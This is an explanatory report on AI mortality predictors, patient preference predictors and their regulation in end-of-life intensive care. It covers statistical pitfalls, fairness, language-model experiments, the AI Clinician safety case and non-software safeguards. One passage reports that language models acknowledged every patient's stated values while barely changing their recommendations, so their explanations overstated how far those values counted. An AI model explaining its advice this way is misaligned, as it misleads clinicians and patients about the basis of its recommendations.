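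They accept that an AI could make some disputes worse by adding a third opinion. They are also willing to use programs whose predictions cannot be explained, if the predictions are accurate enough, because doctors cannot always explain their own. Accepting unexplained predictions is the weakest part of the proposal. By their own account, many disputes arise because doctors do not explain the prognosis or their real reasons for stopping treatment. A family that already distrusts the doctor may have little reason to trust a prediction that nobody can explain.

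One proposal for preventing self-fulfilling predictions is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also learn from patients whose doctors had not seen an AI's prediction, or from patients who received treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome.

### When nobody records why treatment stopped

In the earlier example, this remedy recovers the true survival rate of 20%. If researchers give no weight to the 80 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, four of the remaining 20 are survivors. The remedy works here because the example assumes that doctors withdrew treatment without regard to patients' prospects.

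Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 patients have severe damage on a brain scan and a 10% chance of survival with treatment, while the other 20 have less damage and a 60% chance. With full treatment, eight of the first group and 12 of the second would survive, so the true survival rate is still 20%. Doctors look at the scans and withdraw treatment from 70 of the 80 patients with severe damage and from 10 of the other 20.

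| | Severe damage | Less damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would survive with treatment | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Treatment continues | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Survive | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Researchers who count every patient get a survival rate of 7%, which is far too low, but excluding patients whose treatment doctors withdrew raises it to 7 out of 20, or 35%, which is far too high. Counting each withdrawal as about a fifth of a patient would give the correct rate of 20%, but researchers would have to know that rate already to choose the weight.

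If the records include the scans, there is a better method, called inverse probability weighting. Each patient whose treatment continued stands in for similar patients whose treatment stopped:

weight = 1 / (share of similar patients whose treatment continued)

Treatment continued for one in eight patients with severe damage, so each of those who stayed on treatment counts as eight patients. It continued for half of the others, so each of those who stayed on it counts as two. The estimate is (1 × 8 + 6 × 2)/100, or 20%. But if nobody recorded the scan results that led doctors to stop treatment, all 20 patients who stayed on it get the same weight of five, and the estimate goes back to 35%.

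In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2025), Healy, Edlow and Bodien tested these methods on 10,000 simulated sets of 500 patients with brain injuries. The true chance of a good outcome was always 27.5%, and doctors withdrew treatment from about a quarter of the patients. The table shows the average estimates.

| Withdrawal depended on | Leaving these patients out | Counting them as poor outcomes | Inverse probability weighting |
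|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Six recorded facts | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| One unrecorded fact | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Recorded and unrecorded facts | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| A poor outcome being certain | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |

Weighting gave the right answer when the records contained every reason for withdrawing treatment. When a reason was missing, the estimate was wrong by about one percentage point, much less than in the invented example. The error would probably grow if the unrecorded reason mattered more or if doctors withdrew treatment more often, as they do after cardiac arrest. These errors are averages for all patients. A prediction for the sickest patients may rest on the few whose treatment continued, so one unexpected survivor could change it greatly.

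The last row shows the risk of assuming that doctors are always too pessimistic. If doctors stop treatment only for patients who could not have done well, weighting makes recovery look more likely than it is. Families could then agree to months of treatment in false hope. Researchers can't tell from the outcomes which row describes their hospital, because every patient whose treatment stopped has died.

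The proposal by Prince and colleagues depends on records that often don't exist. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* (Taran, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 recent trials in patients with acute brain injuries. Only 17 reported how often doctors withdrew treatment, and only 10 gave the reasons. In the paper's simulations, withdrawing treatment from patients who could have recovered well reversed the statistical conclusion in a median of 22.1% of trials. Everyday hospital records are unlikely to be more complete than those of a major trial.

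To weight a death correctly, a developer would need to know whether the doctor had seen a prediction and whether treatment stopped because of the prognosis, the patient's wishes or a shortage of beds. A patient who refused a ventilator for religious reasons may have had excellent prospects, while one whose doctors saw no hope probably had poor ones, but without the reason, both records show only a withdrawal and a death.

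Learning from patients who were treated despite a poor prediction has a similar problem. Their doctors may have noticed a hopeful sign that the program missed, so these patients may have done better than others with the same prediction would have. Some researchers use data from places where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing treatment. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

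### Different errors in different groups

A program can be equally well calibrated for two groups of patients and still make very different mistakes about them. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group A will die, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the patients the program flags die, as do 10% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and died | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged but survived | 24 | 8 |
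| Not flagged but died | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged and survived | 36 | 72 |

Flagged patients had the same risk of death in both groups, but the program wrongly flagged 24 of the 60 survivors in group A (40%) and 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). It missed 10% of the deaths in group A and 40% of those in group B. Prince and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that developers generally can't equalize all of these measures when the groups have different death rates. Developers therefore have to choose which errors matter more.

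The choice depends on what doctors do with the flag. If it prompts a conversation, group B loses more, because more of its dying patients never get one. If it leads doctors to withdraw treatment, group A is in greater danger. Group A's higher death rate may come from worse care in the past, and an accurate prediction could then become a reason to give its members worse care again.

Prince and colleagues argue that AI might still be less biased than doctors because it can use details about an individual instead of broad categories, but they do not measure this. They also warn that removing race or sex from the data may not help, since other facts, such as a particular illness, can stand in for them.

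The Pennsylvania trial is somewhat encouraging. Conversations with patients on Medicaid, who had historically had fewer of them, rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of appointments, and Manz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have counteracted doctors' biases. But an increase in conversations does not show that the predictions were as accurate for patients on Medicaid as for everyone else.

### A chance of death is not a verdict on treatment

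Even a perfectly accurate prediction does not settle whether treatment is worthwhile. Prince and colleagues accept that no program can determine how small a chance is too small. The Pennsylvania researchers flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of death because a conversation is a small burden. The hypothetical hospital described by Balcarcel and colleagues denied treatment to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival because the machines were scarce and risky. Both cut-offs reflect a judgment about what is at stake, and neither would make sense in the other setting.

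Donaldson and colleagues interviewed former intensive care patients, who disagreed widely about what chance of survival would justify going through intensive care again. A predicted 20% chance of survival would therefore be a reason for some of them to stop treatment and for others to continue.

A mortality predictor can also miss patients who would want to stop treatment even though they are likely to live. Someone with a 90% chance of surviving, but only by depending on a ventilator permanently, would rank low on a list ordered by risk of death. If a hospital discussed treatment wishes only with the patients at the top of that list, clinicians might never ask this patient whether such a life was acceptable.

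## AI that estimates what a patient would want

A prediction of death cannot show whether a patient would accept life on a ventilator. For patients who can no longer speak for themselves, researchers have proposed preference predictors, programs that estimate which treatment the patient would choose. Relatives and doctors would consider the estimate along with whatever else they know.

### From a simple rule to a personalized program

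The idea grew out of a rule that anyone could apply without a computer. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues used findings from American surveys to predict that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. They applied the rule to hypothetical cases from earlier studies of surrogates. Although it used no information about the individual, it matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates who knew the patients (78.4%). Surrogates usually do worse than this, so the cases were probably easy ones.

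Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a more detailed version based on a survey of 110 to 130 questions for a representative sample of adults. Most questions would be about the respondents themselves, including their age, education, religion, health, mood and experience of illness. The rest would be about treatments, and would describe how burdensome each one is, what condition it could leave the patient in, and how likely and long-lasting that condition would be. A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their choices. For a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury, it would estimate what similar people would want in her situation. Rid and Wendler meant doctors and surrogates to use the model together when both the patient's wishes and the best medical option were unclear.

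Such a predictor would supply a number that the earlier formula for surrogates needs, the share of similar patients who would refuse treatment. Suppose the predictor puts that share at 80%, but a surrogate who is right 68% of the time says the patient would accept treatment. The probability that the patient would refuse is then

(0.32 × 0.80) / (0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20) ≈ 65%

The statistics outweigh the relative's word. This troubles critics because a decision about one person would rest mainly on how other people had answered.

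Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to take a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about an individual patient. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments.

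One example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a personalized one might detect signs in her own writing that she would want it. The personalized predictor would also estimate how certain she was and how much say she would want her family to have.

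### Tests against people's own answers

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first machine-learning preference predictor. Using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, they tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added details of the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each version on data from four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

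The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions did better than the participants' partners. But the improvement over a simple guess may be small. If people wanted resuscitation as often as the Swiss couples studied by Meier and colleagues did, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time.

High accuracy can also hide a failure to identify unusual patients. Nearly everyone in those couples would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they could no longer decide and were unlikely to recover. A program that always predicted refusal in that situation would be about 95% accurate but wrong about every person who wanted treatment. For someone like Helga Wanglie, the useful measure is how often a program identifies people who disagree with the majority.

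There is much less evidence on language models. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It does not give the number of participants or compare the prototype with surrogates. The true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 60% if the figure came from 13 matches out of 15, but would probably be above 80% if it came from 260 out of 300.

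*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) supports the proposal with an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had language models answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched the participants' answers about 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched 68%, not 85%. The survey covered general attitudes, not treatment.

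Other experiments are closer to medicine but didn't use real patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between cancer treatments after seeing examples of each patient's earlier choices. The researchers generated the 50 synthetic patients from real patients' answers. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* also used simulated patients. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. They judged whether the advice fitted a written description, so the scores can't show whether it matched a choice the patient had made.

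*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason for caution about personalization. It tested whether language models could predict a person's judgments about who should receive a kidney after seeing 20 examples of that person's other judgments. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples was 82% accurate when people had to choose one patient and 76% accurate when they could also decline to choose, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well. Judging who deserves a kidney is different from choosing one's own treatment, and further training might work better than showing examples. No published test appears to show that a personalized language model predicts real patients' wishes about life support better than their relatives do.

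### Which way language models lean

A doctor could also ask a general-purpose language model for advice without training it on data about the patient. The advice would depend partly on how readily the model recommends aggressive treatment. There is little direct evidence on whether such models favor prolonging life, and the closest experiment did not use end-of-life cases.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), the physician Sanjay Basu gave four models two cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort. He ran each case once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, each time a different one, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

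| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every response acknowledged the patient's statement, even when the rating hardly moved. A doctor who read only the explanation could easily overestimate how much the patient's wishes had affected the advice. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not help. Telling it to score each option against several criteria helped slightly, but chance could explain the improvement.

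The experiment covered only two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' own ratings, so it cannot establish which model is most aggressive in general. It does show that two models can have different defaults when nobody has mentioned the patient's values. A hospital that used one model for everyone could therefore push many patients in the same direction.

Details of a patient's identity may also affect the answers. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* tested GPT-4o on questions about end-of-life care. Graders found bias in about a third of its answers to questions written to provoke it, and in about a quarter of its answers to questions that varied the patient's identity to see if the response changed. Both figures rose above half when one grader's objection was enough to count an answer as biased, so the graders often disagreed. The bias involved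 age, ethnicity and diagnosis. The questions covered access to care, pain, planning and place of death, so the results don't show whether the model would stop life support sooner for an older patient. No one seems to have published a test of whether disability alone changes a model's advice about life support.

Asking patients about their wishes can also change those wishes. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department. Advice from a language model influenced their preferences about resuscitation about as much as clinicians' advice did, if not more. A program that discusses treatment with patients before recording their wishes could therefore help create the preferences it later predicts.

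### A model of doctors' choices

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) models doctors' decisions instead of patients' wishes. It uses a choice experiment, which infers what matters to people from the options they pick. Thirty-six intensive care specialists and trainees from two Amsterdam hospitals each considered 25 hypothetical patients and, for each one, chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

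The cases varied in 12 ways, including age, frailty, expected organ damage, suffering and the patient's or family's values. The researchers gave each criterion a level, such as 0 for age 40 and 3 for age 85, and estimated a weight for it:

U(option) = constant + Σ weight × level

P(option) = exp(U(option)) / [exp(U(continue)) + exp(U(trial)) + exp(U(withdraw))]

U is an option's score, with withdrawal set at 0, and P is the estimated share of doctors who would choose it. Take a frail 70-year-old like Mr A, who is getting worse and faces another couple of months in intensive care. Assume that he could have expected to live one to five years before he fell ill, that his suffering is limited, and that he will be left with severe lung impairment but no other new impairment. The published weights then give these results:

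| Patient's or family's view of future disability | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The patient's values clearly influenced the doctors, but age could matter more. Raising the patient's age from 40 to 85 lowers the score for continuing treatment by 5.55 points, while the patient's view that disability is most likely unacceptable lowers it by 3.28. Other things being equal, the model predicts that doctors would withdraw treatment more readily from an 85-year-old who might accept disability than from a 40-year-old who probably would not. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model assumes that each step in age has the same effect, and further analysis suggested that the effects differ.

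The model's accuracy is moderate. Its reported fit implies that it typically assigned a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Doctors may have disagreed with one another or considered things the model left out. For example, the cases did not name a disease, and they described a single moment, whereas real teams reassess a patient repeatedly.

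The Amsterdam model is correct when it matches the doctors' choices, whereas a preference predictor is correct when it matches the patient's. The model could therefore be perfectly accurate and still give age more weight than the patient would. It also has only two settings for the patient's values, and neither represents a patient who definitely wants treatment. In similar experiments, members of the public chose withdrawing treatment more often than doctors and nurses did, which is another reason not to substitute doctors' preferences for patients'.

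The model can still help doctors notice what drives their decisions. Its website shows the share of colleagues who would choose each option and uses color to show how each criterion affects the result. Thoral and colleagues do not present the majority's choice as advice, but acknowledge that the display could reinforce that choice. A doctor who sees that only 9% of colleagues would continue treatment may hesitate to defend an unusual patient's request.

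### Whether a prediction can stand in for a decision

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a person's deliberate statement of what they want respects their autonomy better than a prediction does, even an accurate one. Writing an advance directive involves making a decision, but someone whose preferences are inferred from their emails may never have considered the question.

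Earp and colleagues reply that when a patient has left no directive, the usual alternative is a relative's prediction, which is often wrong. They also discuss a proposal for a program to draft an advance directive while the person can still decide, which the person could then correct and approve. This would answer much of the objection, but it would require people to act before they become ill, and many never complete a directive.

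Supporters must also decide what the program should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would say. For instance, they would not withhold intravenous drugs just because the patient would have refused them out of a fear of needles. This aim is hard to test. The Swiss study counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's answer. If a prediction differed from that answer, researchers could not easily tell whether the program had made a mistake or identified a deeper value.

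*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests looking at the patient's original words instead. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a program might find an old email the patient sent to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke. In it, the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Once the patient's family read the email, the prediction would add little. Searching thousands of messages for such evidence may be a better use of the program than prediction, because relatives could judge for themselves how seriously the patient meant it.

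### Changed minds, family pressure and privacy

Old emails may express wishes the patient no longer holds. Earp and colleagues answer that a personalized predictor could use material from the patient's last weeks or months, while an advance directive may be many years old. Recent material would help if the patient's views had been changing before the illness, but it could not show how the patient would adapt to a disability that began with the illness.

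Critics also worry that relatives will find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would keep people responsible for the decision and let families decline to see the prediction unless the patient had wanted it used. They think a disagreement with the program could help relatives notice when fears or finances were influencing them. It could also make a grieving relative feel accused, and Earp and colleagues accept that only testing can show which effect is more common.

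Surrogates seem open to the idea. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for others, 21 of whom supported using predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Participants generally wanted surrogates to control how the prediction was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. That fear is reasonable, because a hospital that wanted to stop treatment could present a predicted refusal as the patient's own wish.

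Personalized predictors would also need access to private material. Earp and colleagues suggest that, ideally, the patient would give permission in advance and the program would run on a local computer, so the data would stay there. If nobody had asked the patient, a surrogate could give permission, or the program could use only public posts. Local software protects the data from outsiders, but a patient might object just as strongly to relatives learning what the emails contained. Public posts avoid that problem but may show only what the person wanted others to see.

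### What hypothetical cases leave out

In October 2025, *Patient preference predictors revisited* reported that no hospital had successfully put a preference predictor into practice. It attributed this to designs that try to predict a few general preferences for every setting and ignore timing and relationships. After a severe brain injury, for example, a family may first have to decide whether to allow more time for recovery, and only later whether to accept a tracheostomy. A single answer about resuscitation would not help much with either decision.

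Hypothetical cases let researchers give everyone the same facts and change one at a time. But the cases usually present the prognosis as settled, while real families hear estimates that change from day to day and may not believe them. Someone answering a survey also isn't in pain, has no frightened relatives nearby and won't have to live with the result. A program could therefore predict survey answers perfectly and still be wrong about what the same person would choose in intensive care.

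Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would record their wishes and compare them with predictions based on earlier information. If a patient recovered, researchers would ask again. This would be a much better test, though a patient's views after recovery may differ from their earlier ones.

Survivors' reports would also miss the most serious mistakes. If a program wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and doctors stop it, the patient dies and can't correct the prediction, whereas a survivor who was wrongly predicted to accept treatment may later be able to object. Retraining the program only on survivors' reports could therefore make it too quick to predict refusal.

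## Laws, guidance and hospital procedures

Hospitals need to find a program's most dangerous errors before they use it on patients. Regulators could help by requiring developers to disclose what they trained the program to maximize, to test it on outcomes other than death, and to make it account for a patient's refusal of treatment. As of early December 2026, none of the main American, European or international rules clearly requires all three.

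| Rule or guidance | Disclose the training goal? | Test outcomes other than death? | Account for refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on decision-support software (not binding) | No | No | No |
| US certification rule for health records (AI disclosures end December 28, 2026) | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act (duties for medical devices have not started) | Yes, to regulators | No particular outcome | Not explicitly |
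| World Health Organization guidance (not binding) | General transparency only | No particular outcome | General respect for autonomy |
| Joint Commission guidance for hospitals (voluntary) | No | No | No |

### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that support doctors' decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its guidance. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version. It reissued the guidance with a minor correction later that month.

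Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous readings from a monitor.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors use in caring for patients, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
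4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The AI Clinician would probably fail the last two conditions and so count as a device. It recommends a specific dose, and doctors treating septic shock have to act quickly. The FDA argues that people in a hurry have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The agency lists software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as an example of a device.

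Whether the FDA intends to regulate a program that predicts death depends largely on how urgent its use is and what type of data it analyzes. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning and for discussions with patients. It does intend to regulate a program that predicts death in the hospital from nearly real-time measurements and prompts doctors to escalate care at once. A program designed to prompt conversations could therefore go unreviewed, even if some doctors later used its predictions as a reason to withdraw treatment.

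For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. A developer could comply by explaining that it had used reinforcement learning on thousands of hospital records, without mentioning the reward. It could also report deaths as the only outcome. The guidance mentions patients' preferences only once, as one of several inputs to a hypothetical program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment.

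The FDA also recommends that a program's inputs include all material information and that the program tell doctors when expected data are missing. A hospital could reasonably argue that a refusal of treatment is material information, but the FDA does not mention refusals, and its recommendations are not binding.

Programs that count as devices must meet further requirements, which the FDA sets out elsewhere. If the AI Clinician were classified as a device, the FDA would oversee it, but that alone would not determine whether its developers had to measure anything beyond survival.

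### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users information about any predictive tool they supply with it.

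*Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the requirement, lists everything developers had to disclose. They had to describe a tool's intended use, its known risks, how they had tested it and how they would monitor it. They also had to say which patients they had left out of the training data. For a program like the AI Clinician, hospitals would have learned that the researchers had tried to remove patients whose doctors withdrew treatment.

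The list did not include the tool's training goal. Developers had to cite any studies of the tool's effect on illness, deaths, length of stay or other outcomes, but they could state that this information was unavailable. They also had to analyze risks to safety, fairness, privacy and five other characteristics, none of which was respect for patients' wishes. Hospitals could add their own items, including the training goal.

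ONC finalized the repeal of these disclosures on October 26, 2026, in a broader rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which aims to reduce the burden on developers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical AI blog, reports that the disclosures and the duty to manage risks end on December 28. ONC argued that clinicians rarely read the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination.

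A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some replied that the disclosures were mainly read by the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not by doctors at the bedside. This is a strong objection, because a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a program if its training data is flawed, while a doctor on a night shift can do little about the flaw. The repeal matters most for mortality predictors, which hospitals already use and which are more likely than dosing programs to escape FDA review.

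The remaining federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by the tools they use. It could help a patient whom a program disadvantaged because of a disability, but it would not help a patient who had refused a treatment and whose case the program handled like everyone else's.

### Europe, the World Health Organization and hospital accreditation

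The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to requiring disclosure of the training goal. Most AI that recommends treatment would count as high-risk, because European law already requires an outside body to assess such software as a medical device. The developer of a high-risk system must keep a technical file that states what the system was designed to optimize. Regulators and the assessors can read the file, but hospitals receive only instructions for use, which include the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks.

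Developers must also choose measures suited to the system's purpose and test the system against them. Separate European rules on medical devices require evidence of a benefit relevant to patients. Survival clearly qualifies, so a developer could comply without finding out how survivors were living.

The EU's AI Act does not mention refusals of treatment, but it requires developers to identify risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes free and informed consent in medicine. A regulator could therefore argue that a developer should have considered the risk of recommending treatment a patient had refused. The act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output, but this protects a patient only if those people know about the refusal.

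Under the act as passed, these duties would begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of the duties would not apply directly. Under any of these versions, a hospital buying such a device in December 2026 can't yet rely on the duties.

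The World Health Organization (WHO) published ethical guidance on AI for health in 2021. The first of its six principles is to protect autonomy, which includes keeping people in control of medical decisions. The WHO's 2023 guidance for regulators suggests that randomized trials may be appropriate for the riskiest tools. Both documents are advisory, and neither specifies that a trial should measure disability or check whether treatment matched patients' wishes.

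The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital could work on all seven without asking what a program was trained to maximize.

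### The safety case for the AI Clinician

When rules let developers choose which risks to address, safety depends heavily on which risks they think of. Festor and colleagues, a group that included the AI Clinician's designers, published an unusually clear example. They used a method from safety engineering in which researchers list the hazards a system could cause, turn each into a precise test, measure how often the system fails, and retrain it to fail less often.

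With advice from clinicians, they defined four hazards that cover giving too little or too much of the program's two treatments. They then searched 984,269 time points in past patients' records for situations where each hazard could arise.

| Hazard | Time points at risk | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
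| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended hazardous actions less often than doctors took them for three of the four hazards. The remaining hazard, third in the table, showed no clear difference. The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action. Across all four hazards, doctors took 21,489 hazardous actions, the original program recommended 20,079, and the retrained program recommended 18,929.

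The hazards do not include treating a patient against their wishes, and the first hazard, leaving low blood pressure untreated, could even make this error more likely. Leaving it untreated is dangerous for someone who wants to survive sepsis but appropriate for someone who has refused vasopressors and chosen comfort, and the definition does not distinguish between them. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which suggests that they often had reasons the definition does not include. Festor and colleagues suggest one such reason, that some patients were otherwise fairly well.

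The researchers tried to exclude patients with limits on their treatment, but acknowledge that some patients at the end of life remained. They warn that these patients made doctors look less safe than they were and distorted what the program learned. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, one 30-point penalty counted as much as a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. The retraining was meant to improve safety, but it may therefore have pushed the program further toward treating patients who had chosen to stop treatment.

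The study also estimated each policy's value at 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Values so close to the maximum of 100 are even harder to believe than the original study's 84.5, but the counts of hazardous actions do not depend on these estimates.

The method could cover refusals if researchers defined a fifth hazard, recommending a treatment the patient has refused, and counted how often it occurs among patients whose refusals are on record. They would need to put those patients back into the test data and give the program access to the refusals. A penalty would be a poor remedy, though, because the program still recommended about 94% as many hazardous actions after retraining as before. A filter would be safer for clear refusals.

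### Trials of treatment with an agreed end

Doctors already have ways to prevent unwanted treatment without software. One is a time-limited trial, in which the team and the patient or family agree to try a treatment for a set period and judge the result by signs they chose in advance. On Mr A's first day on a ventilator, for instance, they might have agreed to meet again after five days and to consider comfort care if he still needed as much oxygen and vasopressor.

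In a 2021 study, Dong Chang and colleagues trained doctors in the intensive care units of three public hospitals in California to hold family meetings and offer time-limited trials to patients at risk of treatment that would not benefit them. The share of patients whose families had a formal meeting rose from 60% to 96%, and the median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days. About 58% of patients died in the hospital both before and after the training.

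The results suggest that families can agree to stop sooner without more patients dying, but the study had only 209 patients, so chance could have hidden a difference in the death rate of about 13 percentage points in either direction. The study also compared two periods at the same hospitals, so other changes in care may have contributed to the results. No single trial length suits all patients. A 2016 simulation by Mark Shrime and colleagues suggested that one to four days might be enough for patients with solid tumors and a poor prognosis, while patients with blood cancers might need longer.

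A program trained only on survival has no review date, so it would keep recommending doses on the sixth day of Mr A's five-day trial. A hospital could set the software to hide its advice from the review date until a doctor confirms that treatment should continue, although no one appears to have tested this.

### Ethics consultation

If the family and team disagree at the review, they can ask for an ethics consultation, in which a trained person or committee helps them clarify the facts and values involved.

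Lawrence Schneiderman, who had helped write the 1990 definition of futility, led a randomized trial of such consultations, published in 2003. It included 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals, all in cases involving conflicts over values. Consultations did not change the overall death rate. Among patients who died in the hospital, those offered a consultation spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Most of the doctors, nurses, patients and surrogates who took part found the consultations helpful.

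Shorter treatment before death is consistent with resolving disputes well, but it doesn't prove that the treatment matched what patients wanted. The benefit may also depend on whether there is a dispute. A later trial offered an ethics consultant's help for patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care, whether or not anyone disagreed, and found no clear reduction in treatment.

### Orders that travel with the patient

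An advance directive usually needs interpretation, and a paramedic may have no time to read one. Many American states therefore use portable orders, often called POLST forms, which a clinician signs after discussing treatment with a seriously ill person. The orders apply at home, in an ambulance and in a hospital. They cover resuscitation and whether the person should receive full treatment, some treatments or comfort care only.

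Erik Fromme and colleagues compared the orders on these forms with where people died, using records of about 58,000 deaths in Oregon in 2010 and 2011. Of the people whose orders asked for comfort care, 6.4% died in a hospital, compared with 44.2% of those whose orders asked for full treatment and 34.2% of those with no form in the state's registry. The forms probably explain only part of the difference, because people who want to avoid hospitals may also arrange hospice care or have families who support that choice.

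The orders often fail once a patient reaches the hospital. In 2020, Robert Lee and colleagues reported on patients in Washington State who had such forms and were hospitalized near the end of life. Of those whose orders limited treatment, 38% received intensive care that appeared to conflict with the orders. Some of these patients may have changed their minds when they became acutely ill, and the records could not always show this.

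### Whether anyone can find the directive

American hospitals that accept Medicare must ask adult inpatients whether they have an advance directive and note the answer prominently in the record. They can meet this requirement without having the directive itself on file. In 1995, Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and colleagues studied 114 people who had completed directives before going into the hospital. Staff recognized the directive in only about a quarter of cases. In 2021, Morrison and Meier were among the critics who described the many steps at which advance care planning can fail.

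Electronic records were supposed to make directives easier to find, but a directive may be a scanned page, a note from a clinic visit or a file in another hospital's system. In a 2016 survey, Joshua Lakin and colleagues found that emergency physicians valued these documents but often had trouble finding them.

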